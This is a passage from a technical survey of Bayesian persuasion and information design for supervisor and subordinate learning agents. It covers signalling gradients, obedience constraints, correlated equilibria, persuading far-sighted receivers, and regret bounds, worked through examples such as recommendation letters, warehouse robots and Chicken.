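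*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides commitment into three parts. The sender chooses its signalling scheme before play begins, tells the receiver honestly what the scheme is, and then draws its signals from that scheme. A builder can provide all three by freezing the supervisor's network, giving the subordinate or its designer the signalling probabilities, and logging every signal with the state.

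The log matters because nobody can check a randomised scheme from a single signal. A letter for one weak candidate is consistent with the professor's announced scheme. An auditor would need records of about 100 weak candidates to distinguish a professor who recommends 60 percent of them from one who recommends 50 percent.

Reputation can replace some of these mechanisms. A supervisor that meets many short-lived subordinates has a reason to keep its word, but Lin and colleagues point out that this requires a working reputation system. If earlier subordinates can't tell later ones what happened, the supervisor can announce one scheme and use another. In a warehouse, the robots could share a record of signals and trip times.

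In most hierarchies of learning agents, no one announces the scheme, so the subordinate has to learn it from experience. This makes the exact optimum fragile. At x = 1/2, the employer is indifferent between hiring and not hiring, and the optimum depends on the assumption that it then follows the recommendation, which a learning algorithm need not do.

Suppose the warehouse supervisor leaves a small margin by sending σ = 1 on 60 percent of clear trips instead of two thirds. The robot should now take the corridor whenever it sees σ = 1, which happens on 70 percent of all trips. But the chance of a pallet after σ = 1 is only 36 percent, so the aisle takes 20.7 seconds on average, against 20 for the corridor. Aisle times vary so much between trips that the robot would need about 1,600 aisle trips after σ = 1 to detect this difference. A supervisor that steers a learner therefore has to leave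 a larger margin than the theory requires, or the learner may never discover that following the signal is faster.

### A signalling game for learners

Lin and colleagues extend persuasion to reinforcement learning with what they call a Markov signalling game. At each step, the supervisor sees the state s and the subordinate's observation o, which contains only part of s. It sends a signal σ with probability φ_η(σ|s,o), where η denotes its network parameters. The subordinate then chooses action a with probability π_θ(a|o,σ), where θ denotes its own parameters. The state and the action determine both sides' rewards and the next state. The supervisor takes no other action, and the signal does not directly affect either side's reward.

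This is observation steering with a separate reward for each side. The supervisor's reward can be anything, including the sum of both sides' rewards, in which case the supervisor serves the common good by maximizing its own reward. The game also requires the supervisor's private information to affect the subordinate's reward.

To train the supervisor, Lin and colleagues derive a signalling gradient,

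∇_η V_sup ∝ E[ W_sup(s,a) · ( ∇_η log φ_η(σ|s,o) + ∇_η log π_θ(a|o,σ) ) ]

where V_sup is the supervisor's expected return and W_sup(s,a) is its expected return after the subordinate takes action a in state s. The part with φ_η makes signals more likely if they tend to precede good outcomes, as in any policy gradient method. The part with π_θ is meant to capture how the signal changes the subordinate's action.

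### Is the ordinary gradient biased?

If the subordinate's policy stays fixed during the update, the supervisor can treat the subordinate as part of its environment and the signal as its own action. The standard policy gradient theorem then gives the correct gradient, without the term containing π_θ. Lin and colleagues claim that this gradient is biased because it doesn't depend on the subordinate's action, but that is wrong when the subordinate's policy is fixed.

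The letter example confirms this. Let the employer hire with probability h₁ after a recommendation and h₀ without one. The weak candidates, two thirds of the total, bring the professor

(2/3) [ x h₁ + (1 − x) h₀ ]

The rate of change with x is (2/3)(h₁ − h₀). The ordinary policy gradient weights each signal's payoff by the derivative of its log-probability, which is 1/x for a recommendation and −1/(1 − x) for its absence. Its average is

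(2/3) [ x h₁/x − (1 − x) h₀/(1 − x) ] = (2/3)(h₁ − h₀)

This is exactly the right answer. The employer's behaviour enters through h₁ and h₀, which the professor observes as hires.

For a given signal and fixed θ, the probability π_θ(a|o,σ) doesn't depend on η, so its gradient with respect to η is zero. An appendix to the paper shows the two ways this gradient can become nonzero. One is to treat the signal as a smooth function of η, so that the gradient passes through the signal into the subordinate's network. The other is to let θ depend on η, because the supervisor's signals shape what the subordinate learns.

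The experiments compute the gradient through the signal using the Gumbel-Softmax technique, which replaces each discrete signal with a smooth approximation during training, much as DIAL passes a continuous message. Using this gradient can make learning less noisy, but it doesn't correct a bias. In a one-step problem with continuous signals and a fixed subordinate, the part with φ_η and the part with π_θ would each equal the full gradient on average, so their sum would be twice the gradient. A builder without access to the subordinate's network can therefore use an ordinary policy gradient and collect more data.

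An ordinary policy gradient leaves out the subordinate's future learning. If the employer currently hires everyone with a letter and no one without, then h₁ = 1 and h₀ = 0, and the gradient for x is 2/3 however large x already is. This gradient is correct for the employer's current policy, but following it takes the professor past x = 1/2, where the letters stop being worth following and the employer learns to ignore them. Lin and colleagues leave the gradient through the subordinate's learning to future work and use a constraint to prevent this collapse.

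### Keeping the signal worth following

The extended obedience constraint compares the subordinate's responses to different signals. For every pair of signals σ and σ′, it requires

Σ_s d(s) φ(σ|s,o) Σ_a [ π(a|o,σ) − π(a|o,σ′) ] W_sub(s,a) ≥ 0

Here d(s) is how often the state occurs under the current policies, and W_sub(s,a) is the subordinate's expected return after action a. Across the states where the supervisor sends σ, the subordinate's usual response to σ must earn the subordinate at least as much, on average, as its response to σ′ would. If the employer hires only after a recommendation, this condition again gives x ≤ 1/2.

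During training, the supervisor receives a penalty of λ times any violation. In the letter example, raising x past 1/2 adds 2/3 per unit of x to the professor's reward and 2λ/3 to the penalty, so the penalty stops the professor only if λ is greater than 1. The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, and Lin and colleagues set it by hand. They also tried adjusting λ automatically, but that did worse.

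When the subordinate acts the same way after every signal, the difference in the brackets is zero, so the constraint holds for any scheme. The constraint can therefore keep the subordinate from starting to ignore the signals, but it can't make the subordinate respond again at the ignored-signal equilibrium. It also compares only responses that the subordinate already gives to some signal, so it doesn't account for a better action that the subordinate never takes. Finally, it requires an estimate of the subordinate's own returns, which a builder may not have for an agent someone else designed.

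Lin and colleagues also recommend that signals describe the state instead of naming an action. They argue that with one signal per action, the subordinate either obeys or ignores the supervisor entirely, and the supervisor will inevitably give some bad recommendations during training. With more signals than actions, several signals can lead to the same action, and the supervisor can make small changes to its scheme without undoing everything the subordinate has learned.

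This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because no two versions differ only in whether the signals carry information or instructions. In the letter task, the professor has two signals and the employer has two actions. Lin and colleagues warn against this arrangement, but their constrained methods succeeded with it. More detail can also do harm, as it did in HAMMER. It makes sense to test both kinds of signal before choosing one.

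### Letters and apples

In the letter experiment, the employer learned with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value. Lin and colleagues ran each method with at least 15 random seeds and kept the failed runs in the results. The table gives the theoretical payoffs for the outcome each method reached.

| How the professor learned | Outcome | Professor | Employer |
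|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Employer hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Employer hires nobody | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary policy gradient with constraints | Professor's optimum | about 2/3 | about 0 |
| Signalling gradient with constraints | Professor's optimum | about 2/3 | about 0 |

The difference here came from the constraint, not the choice of gradient. DIAL led to honesty because it trains the sender only to help the receiver.

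The professor used 1 for strong candidates in some runs and 0 in others, and the employer learned the right meaning each time. This variation undercuts Lin and colleagues' suggestion that a trained supervisor should be able to persuade any rational subordinate it meets later. A new employer that had learned the opposite code would hire the wrong candidates until it relearned the signals or somebody told it which code the supervisor uses.

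The builder can also influence how the two sides share the gain. Lin and colleagues measured honesty by how much the probability of sending 1 differed between strong and weak candidates. This difference is 1 for an honest professor and 1/2 at the professor's optimum. It grew with λ and with ε, an extra margin that the supervisor's signals had to leave for the subordinate. It levelled off once λ passed 3.75 or ε passed 0.15.

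The other task, Reaching Goals, has episodes of 50 steps. The subordinate moves around a small grid that always contains one red and one green apple. It earns a reward only for reaching the green apple but sees only its own position. The supervisor sees both apples and earns a reward only when the subordinate reaches the red one. At every step, each agent also receives a penalty for the subordinate's distance from the apple that earns that agent a reward. An apple reappears at random after the subordinate reaches it. The supervisor's signal is a picture with the same layout as the grid.

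The apples are seldom in the same place, and the conflict gets worse as the map grows. Lin and colleagues tested 3×3 and 5×5 maps, again with at least 15 seeds, and concluded that the signalling gradient was essential in this task, unlike in the letter task. Since the ordinary gradient isn't biased for a fixed subordinate, the advantage probably comes from less noisy learning over many steps and a much larger set of signals. On the 3×3 map, the supervisor earned less when the subordinate could see more, and least when the subordinate could see the green apple. Nobody has worked out the best possible payoff for this task, so the results show which methods did better but not how close they came to U*.

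### Subordinates that plan ahead

The letter game ends after one decision. In a longer task, the subordinate may care about the signals it will receive later, and this changes what the supervisor can get it to do now.

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a supervisor and a subordinate who both see the state. At each step, only the supervisor sees a randomly drawn fact that affects both agents' rewards. The supervisor commits in advance to a scheme for what it will reveal to the subordinate. A myopic subordinate takes the action with the best immediate reward, while a far-sighted one maximises its total discounted reward.

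An algorithm can find the best scheme for a myopic subordinate in polynomial time. In each state, the obedience constraints determine which behaviour the supervisor can induce through its advice. The supervisor then plans as if it chose the subordinate's actions itself, within those constraints.

This method fails when the subordinate is far-sighted, because whether it obeys in one state depends on the advice it expects in others, so the menus are no longer independent. Gan and colleagues prove that even finding an approximately optimal scheme is then NP-hard. Let λ now be the number of states in which the hidden fact is uncertain. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always guarantee a share of the best payoff that shrinks appreciably more slowly than 1/λ, even if the hidden fact has only two possible values. Reinforcement learning agents are normally far-sighted, since they maximise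 a discounted total of rewards, so this hardness result applies to them.

The result concerns the worst case and schemes that depend only on the current state or a fixed number of past steps. But a small example from the paper shows how advice that is too good can backfire. The subordinate can gain from the supervisor's advice at one location. It then moves to a second, where it can continue to where the supervisor wants it to go or turn back. Both agents halve the value of a reward for each step it is delayed.

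| Subordinate | Scheme | Supervisor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | No signals | 0 |
| Myopic | Full information | 6 |
| Far-sighted | Full information | 4/3 |
| Far-sighted | Correct advice 55% of the time | 5.55 |
| Far-sighted | Full information, withdrawn after any disobedience | 6 |

The myopic subordinate takes the advice and continues, but the far-sighted one keeps returning to the first location for more good advice and never reaches the place the supervisor cares about. The supervisor can prevent this by making its advice only slightly better than chance, so that the subordinate gains little by going back. Threatening to stop all advice if the subordinate disobeys works even better.

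Gan and colleagues show how to compute such threats efficiently. They first find the best scheme for a subordinate that plans ahead but assumes it will never receive another signal. This is no harder than the myopic case, because this subordinate's estimate of its future reward doesn't depend on the scheme. Adding the threat makes obeying optimal even for a subordinate that plans ahead and expects further signals. The supervisor earns the same payoff, although a better scheme may exist.

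The threat is better suited to a subordinate that calculates than to one that explores, because a single departure from the advice ends all advice permanently. A learner that departs from the advice on 5 percent of steps to explore has a 92 percent chance of triggering the threat within 50 steps. The builder would have to make the threat temporary or switch it on only after training, and the proof covers neither version.

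In simulations with randomly generated tasks, the best schemes for myopic subordinates earned the supervisor almost as much as full control, even when the two sides' rewards were unrelated. The schemes fell further short of full control when the two sides' interests conflicted. Threats against far-sighted subordinates produced similar results. These results are encouraging, but the simulated subordinates knew the scheme and responded perfectly.

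### Paying with promises

A supervisor can also reward obedience with better information later. Suppose the warehouse supervisor badly needs the aisle free on the robot's first trip of the day but not on the second. With signals about the first trip alone, it can get the robot to take the corridor at most 75 percent of the time. To do better, it asks the robot to take the corridor on the first trip whatever is in the aisle, and promises an honest signal on the second trip in return.

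If the robot agrees, it needs 20 seconds for the first trip and an average of 12.5 for the second, for a total of 32.5. If it refuses and gets no signals, it needs 17.5 seconds for each trip, for a total of 35. The robot therefore agrees, and the supervisor is certain to have the aisle free. A promise that the second trip would take at most 15 seconds on average would have been just enough to make it agree.

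Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Their supervisor keeps track of one number, the promise ι, which is the least total reward that the subordinate can expect from now on. Its advice depends on the state, on what it alone can see, and on ι. After each step, it replaces ι with a new promise ι′. The supervisor is honest if, on average,

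r_sub + ι′ ≥ ι

so that the immediate reward and the new promise together cover the old one. The subordinate obeys if the recommended action's reward plus ι′ is at least as much as it could get by taking another action and then carrying on without advice. Both conditions concern a single step, so the algorithm never has to check the exponentially many possible histories.

The promise records only what the supervisor owes the robot. Suppose the supervisor needs the aisle free on some mornings but not on others, and would always slightly prefer the robot to use the corridor. The robot starts the second trip in the same place either way, but the supervisor owes it an honest signal only if the supervisor asked for a detour on the first trip. If the supervisor's signals depend only on the current state, they can't reflect this difference, so the supervisor must either be equally honest on both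 kinds of morning or never ask for the detour.

In an example from Bernasconi and colleagues, the supervisor can earn at most 25 with a scheme that has no memory and at most 30 with one that does. They compare it to a ride-sharing company that wants drivers at a distant airport. The company can give a profitable trip to a driver who arrived with an empty car, and a quick, cheap one to a driver who already earned a fare on the way.

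Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and considers promises on a fine grid of values. It finds a scheme that gives the supervisor at least as much reward as the best fully persuasive scheme, although the subordinate might gain up to ε by disobeying. It runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and the problem size. This is consistent with the hardness results, which apply to schemes that remember nothing or only a fixed number of steps. Bernasconi and colleagues prove a similar hardness result for schemes without memory in their own setting.

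The algorithm needs a full model of the task and both sides' rewards. It also assumes that the supervisor stops giving advice after any disobedience, so a learner that disobeys while exploring causes the same problem as before. The subordinate must also know what it has been promised. A policy network without memory can't work this out from past steps, so a builder would probably have to include ι in the signal and let the subordinate learn that a high ι tends to precede high rewards.

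Promises depend on commitment even more than single signals do. When the second trip begins, the robot has already made its detour, and a supervisor that prefers the corridor would gain by breaking its promise. If the robot expects this, it refuses the detour.

### When the subordinate refuses

So far the supervisor has made the only offer, and the subordinate has accepted any offer at least as good as receiving no signals. *Information Bargaining* treats this as one possible outcome of a negotiation. The employer can walk away by ignoring every letter, which reduces both payoffs to 0. The professor therefore has an advantage both because it knows which candidates are strong and because it makes the first offer.

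Suppose the employer moves first and announces that it will follow the letters only if its expected payoff is at least as high as the professor's. With a fraction x of weak candidates recommended, the condition is

1/3 − 2x/3 ≥ 1/3 + 2x/3

and only x = 0 satisfies it. The professor can be honest and earn 1/3, or refuse and earn nothing. The employer has extracted all the information just by committing first. In repeated play, it could achieve the same by hiring nobody for a while, at no cost compared with the professor's optimum, where it earns 0 anyway.

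*Information Bargaining* tests these ideas by describing the games to language models and instructing them to act as rational, self-interested players. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, came close enough to the known solutions of simpler games to qualify for the main test. In repeated persuasion games with a maximum payoff of 2/3, o3 averaged 0.66 over 12 runs when the same side always made the offer. When the sides took turns, whichever side made the final offer averaged 0.49.

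Taking turns clearly weakened the first-offer advantage, but 0.49 is still well above an equal split of 1/3. In the matching bargaining game without letters, the average was 0.40, closer to equality. The experiment also shows only how language models reason about a game they have read about, not whether agents that learn from rewards would discover refusal by themselves.

An ordinary subordinate network probably wouldn't refuse its supervisor's signaling scheme, because it receives one signal at a time and can't infer the scheme from a single signal. Similarly, a reader can't tell from one recommendation letter whether the professor recommends half of the weak candidates or none of them. To refuse a scheme, the subordinate needs a record of past signals and outcomes. Refusing also helps only if the supervisor can still change its scheme. If the supervisor is frozen, a subordinate that ignores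 useful signals just loses reward.

Who gains therefore depends partly on which network the builder freezes first. Freezing the professor at x = 1/2, or slightly below it, and letting the employer learn gives the professor nearly 2/3. Freezing the employer with a rule that punishes dishonest schemes gives each side 1/3. But if the builder freezes an employer that hires everyone with a letter and lets the professor keep learning, the professor will recommend every candidate. For each candidate, the professor then earns 1 and the employer loses 1/3, which is worse for the employer than never reading a letter.

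## Steering several subordinates at once

Suppose two robots reach opposite ends of a single-lane aisle, and the supervisor tells both that the aisle is clear. Each robot learns that no pallet is in the way. A robot that has also learned that the other gets the same message can expect the other to drive in too, so the two may meet in the middle. With several subordinates, a signal gives each one information about the task and what the others will probably do. Information about the others can be useful even to a robot that sees the whole state.

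A signal is public if every subordinate receives it and knows that the others do, and private if only one subordinate receives it. HCPO's conductor broadcasts one public instruction to all its agents, while TAG's supervisors send each subordinate its own signal.

### Two robots and one aisle

The two robots are playing what game theorists call Chicken. Each can yield or go. The rewards in this version are as follows, with robot A's first.

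| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither robot can earn more by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always yields. In the third, both choose at random. If the other robot yields with probability q, yielding earns 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q on average and going earns 7q. These are equal at q = 2/3, so in the third equilibrium each robot yields two-thirds of the time and earns 14/3, or about 4.67, on average. The robots collide in one encounter out of nine.

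A public signal can't raise this average. Both robots see the signal, so their responses to it must form one of the three equilibria. The robots earn 9 in total in the first two and 28/3 in the third, so no mixture gives them more than 14/3 each on average. For example, if the supervisor tosses a coin in public to decide who goes, the robots don't collide, but each earns only 4.5 on average.

Private signals do better. Suppose the supervisor tells both robots to yield with probability 1/2, tells only A to go with probability 1/4, and tells only B to go with probability 1/4. If both obey, each earns

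(1/2) × 6 + (1/4) × 7 + (1/4) × 2 = 5.25

A robot told to go knows that the other will yield, so it earns 7 by going and would earn only 6 by yielding. For a robot told to yield, the probability that the other will also yield is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Yielding and going then both earn 14/3 on average, so it has no reason to disobey. Robert Aumann introduced this kind of arrangement, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974.

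The supervisor can't get the robots to earn 6 each, because they would both have to yield every time. A robot that knows the other will yield earns 7 by going. To find the limit, let x be the probability that the supervisor tells both to yield, and y the probability that it tells only A to go, which is also the probability that it tells only B to go. A robot told to yield loses 1 by obeying if the other yields and gains 2 if the other goes, so it obeys only if

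−x + 2y ≥ 0

Since x + 2y = 1, x can be at most 1/2. The average reward is 6x + 9y = 4.5 + 1.5x, which reaches 5.25 at that limit. Telling both robots to go would only lower this average. An uneven scheme can't do better either, because mixing it equally with its mirror image gives an even scheme with the same average.

The scheme works because the robots are uncertain about each other. The supervisor has to draw both recommendations together, using a shared random number. If it draws them separately, a robot can't infer anything about the other's recommendation from its own, and robots that obey are back in a Nash equilibrium.

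The robots also mustn't see each other's choices while they can still change their own. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) adds the condition that no player wants to revise its action after seeing what the others did. When the players already know the state, only Nash equilibria without randomisation meet this condition. In the aisle, a robot told to yield would drive in as soon as it saw the other stop.

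Learners need a margin too, because at x = 1/2 a robot told to yield earns the same by going. With x = 0.4 and y = 0.3, it earns 4.29 by yielding and 4 by going, and the average reward falls only to 5.1. But if one robot starts going more often before the robots' actions depend on the signals, the other does better by yielding more, which makes going pay off even more for the first. Once the first always goes and the other always yields, neither gains by reacting to its signal.

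### What signals can bring about

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, extended this analysis to games with a hidden state. Let φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ|s) be the probability that the supervisor recommends action aᵢ to subordinate i and actions a₋ᵢ to the others in state s. The resulting outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, for every subordinate i and all actions aᵢ and aᵢ′,

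Σ_s Σ_a₋ᵢ P(s) φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ|s) [ rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(s, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

where rᵢ is subordinate i's reward. This is the obedience constraint for a single subordinate, except that it also averages over what the others do.

These are exactly the outcomes that some set of signals can produce in equilibrium. The supervisor can produce any of them by sending the recommendations as its signals. Conversely, it can replace the signals in any equilibrium with recommendations of the actions they lead to, and each subordinate will still obey, for the same reason that a single subordinate obeys when the supervisor merges signals.

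Subordinates often have their own sensors. The constraint must then hold separately for each observation a subordinate may already have made, as *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) sets out. Better sensors therefore leave the supervisor with the same outcomes to choose from, or fewer.

No signal can induce a strictly dominated action, one that earns less than some alternative in every state and whatever the others do. If aᵢ′ always earns more than aᵢ, every bracket in the formula is negative, so the sum can reach zero only if the supervisor never recommends aᵢ. Suppose each of ten robots can spend 5 seconds on a battery check that saves every other robot 3 seconds. If all ten check, each gains 9 × 3 − 5 = 22 seconds. But a robot always saves 5 seconds by skipping its own check, so no signal will make it check. The builder has to change the reward or make the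 check compulsory.

Linear programming can still find the supervisor's best scheme, but the program grows quickly with the number of subordinates. For ten robots with five moves each, it has 200 obedience constraints but nearly ten million probabilities to choose for each state.

The supervisor also has to know how likely each state is. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) proved in *Sequential Information Design* that if the supervisor has to learn these probabilities as it goes, no algorithm can ensure with high probability that the supervisor's recommendations are worth following in every round, even with one subordinate.

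### When the same signals allow several outcomes

Subordinates can settle on a Bayes correlated equilibrium, but the same signals may also allow other outcomes. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) works out what a designer can achieve if the players settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. It studies games in which each player has two actions and the "high" action becomes more attractive as more of the other players take it.

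In an example from Morris and colleagues, two players decide whether to invest. Investing takes 7 points from player 1 and 8 from player 2. Each investor gets 3 back if the other also invests, and another 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. The designer knows the state and wants as many players as possible to invest.

If the designer can assume that the players will choose the equilibrium it prefers, it always tells player 1 to invest. It tells player 2 to invest whenever the state is good and with probability 4/5 when the state is bad. When told to invest, player 2 believes that the state is good with probability 5/9, so its expected payoff from investing is 9 × 5/9 + 3 − 8 = 0, which is just enough for it to comply. On average, 1.9 players invest.

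But suppose each player expects the other to stay out. Player 1 then expects 4.5 − 7 = −2.5 from investing, and player 2 expects 5 − 8 = −3 even when told to invest. Both therefore stay out, which is also an equilibrium under the same signals. Players who all start by staying out and repeatedly switch to their best response end up there too. A scheme that works only in its best equilibrium is therefore risky for a builder whose robots rarely take an action at the start of training.

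Morris and colleagues require *sequential obedience* to rule out the bad equilibrium. The designer must be able to order the players, possibly randomly, so that each player strictly gains on average from the high action even if only the players before it take that action.

In the example, this allows the designer to have both players invest whenever the state is good and just under half the time when it is bad. At exactly half, a player told to invest believes that the state is good with probability 2/3, which is worth 6 points. If player 1 comes first in the order two thirds of the time and each player counts on the other only when the other comes earlier, player 1 expects 6 + 3 × 1/3 − 7 = 0 and player 2 expects 6 + 3 × 2/3 − 8 = 0. Recommending investment slightly less often in the bad state makes both amounts positive. The designer gets just under 1.5 investors on average instead of 1.9,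 but that number no longer depends on the players' expectations.

The designer sends each player a private number. A public announcement wouldn't be enough, because a player who expects the other to stay out would still lose 1 or 2 points by investing. When the designer wants both to invest, it usually gives them two consecutive numbers, and the lower one goes to whoever comes first in the order. Occasionally, when the state is good, it gives both players the number 1. A player who receives 1 is therefore almost certain that the state is good and invests whatever the other does. A player who receives 2 can count on a player with 1 to invest, which is enough to make investing worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to 3, then 4, and so on.

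This scheme would be hard for a learning agent. The argument requires the numbers to be spread thinly over a long range, so the learner would rarely see each one. The right response to high numbers would also become worthwhile only after the learner had learned the right response to low ones.

Sequential obedience protects the designer against the equilibrium with the least investment. Morris and colleagues show in a supplement that an outcome holds in *every* equilibrium only if it also passes the reverse test, in which players start from the high action and switch to the low one in some order. The investment scheme passes both tests.

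Recommendations alone can give subordinates too little information. Merging signals that lead to the same action is harmless with one subordinate, but with several it can create a bad equilibrium. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example with two agents, a leader and a follower, that each have a target. The leader loses 1 point if it leaves its target, whatever the follower does. The follower does best by going to its own target if the leader does the same, and by staying away if the leader stays away.

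When neither agent knows its role, both will avoid their targets if each expects the other to do so. If the supervisor also tells them their roles, the leader goes to its target, the follower goes to its own, and no other equilibrium remains. Whitmeyer proves that, in games with a hidden state generally, limiting itself to recommendations is safe for a designer only if it assumes that its preferred equilibrium will occur.

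If there is no hidden state, the agents can always ignore the signals and play any Nash equilibrium, as Whitmeyer also points out. In Chicken, the supervisor therefore can't rule out that one robot always goes and the other always yields. It can guarantee the pair at most 9 points in total, compared with 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium.

Releasing information over time can help a designer rule out unwanted equilibria. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies a dynamic version of the games in which the high action becomes more attractive as others take it. It finds that if a designer can achieve an outcome in one equilibrium, the designer can also make that outcome the only equilibrium. This is done partly with deliberately inconclusive signals, so that bad news never makes the players too pessimistic.

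### When more information makes everyone worse off

A single subordinate that responds optimally can't lose by receiving more information, because it can ignore the information. With several subordinates, more information can lower a subordinate's reward, because the others may change what they do. If the two robots in the aisle could read each other's recommendations, the signals would become public, and their average reward would fall from 5.25 to at most 4.67.

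Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2018), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, found a similar effect in traffic. In their model, drivers choose the fastest route they know, and a road gets slower as more drivers use it. The paradox occurs when a group of drivers learns about more roads and their journeys take longer as a result.

In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or go through a midpoint. Two roads, A and B, lead to the midpoint, and two others, C and D, lead from there to the destination. With x units of traffic on a road, the travel time is x on the direct road, x/2 on A, x + 0.75 on B and 4x/3 on C. On D it is always 2. Group 1 has 3.25 units of traffic and knows B, C and the direct road. Group 2 has 1 unit and knows A, D and the direct road. Then group 1 learns about A.

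| Route | Traffic before | Cost before | Traffic after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| B then C | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| A then D | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| A then C | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

Before the change, A followed by C would have had a travel time of only 1.5, but nobody knew both roads. Once group 1 learns about A, many of its drivers take this route. They slow down A, so group 2 moves to the direct road, which also gets slower. Travel time rises from 2.5 to 2.75 for every driver, including those who received the information. Ignoring the information wouldn't help them, because going back to B and C would also take 2.75.

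Acemoglu and colleagues show that the paradox can't occur if a road network consists of sections joined end to end, and every route through a section has at least one road that no other route through that section uses. In any network that doesn't meet this condition, some combination of travel times and traffic produces the paradox. Few real road networks meet the condition, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice.

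Drivers in this model can't use a road they don't know, so learning about A gives group 1 new routes as well as new information. This means the example isn't pure observation steering. A signal gives no new routes to a warehouse robot that already has every corridor on its map, but it creates the same risk if it sends many robots to a corridor they usually avoid. A builder should therefore measure a new signal's effect on the whole fleet, since a trial with one informed robot would miss the congestion.

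### Tasks with many steps

In *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, Tao Zhang and Quanyan Zhu extend information design to Markov games, in which several agents act repeatedly and together determine the next state. At each step, every agent sees the state and receives signals from several sources, then picks one signal and acts. The supervisor controls one source, and the other sources follow fixed rules.

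The supervisor starts with an aim κ(a|s), the probability it wants for each joint action a in each state s. If every agent picks the supervisor's signal, the supervisor achieves this aim as it would with frozen subordinates, by mixing the agents' responses to its signals in the right proportions. But the agents' policies must now also form an equilibrium. To check this, it is enough to consider an agent that deviates for one step and then returns to its usual behaviour. "Obedience" has a different meaning in this paper, where an agent is obedient if it prefers the supervisor's signal to those from other sources.

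Zhang and Zhu's agents all see the state, so the supervisor can't influence them by revealing it. Its signals can still coordinate the agents, and can also affect rewards directly, because an agent's reward may depend on which signal it picked. A signal that affects rewards works partly as a goal. Zhang and Zhu's results therefore cover more than observation steering, and a builder whose signals don't affect rewards can't assume they will achieve the same aims.

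*Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends Bayes correlated equilibrium to several stages, with recommendations that can depend on what has happened so far. It assumes the supervisor knows the states, the agents' own observations and their past actions. A supervisor in a hierarchy often gets this information from its subordinates, and subordinates with interests of their own might gain by misreporting. Most versions of TAG avoid this problem because the workers do not choose the messages sent up the hierarchy.

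Experiments with learning agents have mostly tested easier cases, such as a single subordinate. Lin and colleagues set out to design information for a group of reinforcement learning agents, but their letter and apple tasks each have one supervisor and one subordinate. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) also trains one sender and one receiver. The sender earned more when it could charge for its signals through a contract, but the payment changes the receiver's reward, so the sender no longer influences the receiver through information alone.

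TAG and HAMMER steer several learners at once, but the learners' interests largely agree. When all agents earn the same reward, the best joint action is an equilibrium, and the supervisor can announce it publicly without giving anyone a reason to disobey. Chicken would be a simple test of the harder case, where interests conflict. A builder could train two learners with private recommendations and two more with the same recommendations made public, and see whether only the first pair settles at an average payoff above 14/3.

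## What can be guaranteed while the subordinate keeps learning

The Stackelberg value U* assumes a subordinate that knows the signalling scheme and responds to it perfectly. A learning subordinate makes mistakes, and the supervisor may change the scheme before the subordinate has adapted to it. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove limits, which depend on the subordinate's regret, on how far the supervisor's average payoff can then fall below or rise above U*.

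### Regret and swap regret

Regret is the reward a learner missed by not giving the best fixed response to each signal from the start. Over T rounds it is

Reg(T) = max_d E[ Σₜ ( r_sub(sₜ, d(σₜ)) − r_sub(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where d is any rule that assigns one action to each signal. Suppose the warehouse robot made 100 trips after σ = 1, half of them with a pallet in the aisle. It took the corridor 60 times and the aisle 40 times, and it met a pallet on 20 of its aisle trips. Those 40 trips took 1,000 seconds. The corridor would have taken 800, so the robot's regret for this signal is 200 seconds.

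Swap regret is a stricter measure:

SReg(T) = max_d E[ Σₜ ( r_sub(sₜ, d(σₜ, aₜ)) − r_sub(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

For swap regret, d can also depend on the action the subordinate took, so the comparison includes rules such as replacing the aisle with the stairs whenever the subordinate took the aisle after σ = 1 and leaving all other actions unchanged. Low swap regret implies low regret, but the converse does not hold.

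An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero whatever the supervisor does, and no-swap-regret if the same is true of its average swap regret. Lin and Chen build both kinds by running a separate copy of a standard algorithm for each signal. With m actions, k signals and T rounds, the regret is then of order √(mkT) and the swap regret of order m√(kT). Ignoring constants, two actions, two signals and 10,000 rounds give a regret of about 200 and a swap regret of about 283. With nine actions and five signals, as in TAG's Balance task, the same number of rounds gives about 670 and 2,000.

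No-regret algorithms have to choose partly at random, because an opponent can predict a deterministic learner's next action and make that action worth 0 and all others worth 1 (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). A subordinate that always takes its highest-rated action therefore can't have a no-regret guarantee.

### What a fixed scheme secures

If the supervisor never changes its scheme, the subordinate's average policy over all T rounds earns at most δ = Reg(T)/T less per round than the best response. The supervisor's average payoff equals its payoff against that average policy. The supervisor therefore has to solve a one-round problem in which the subordinate responds only approximately and may make the mistakes that hurt the supervisor most.

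Lin and Chen prove that the supervisor can secure at least

U* − C·√(Reg(T)/T)

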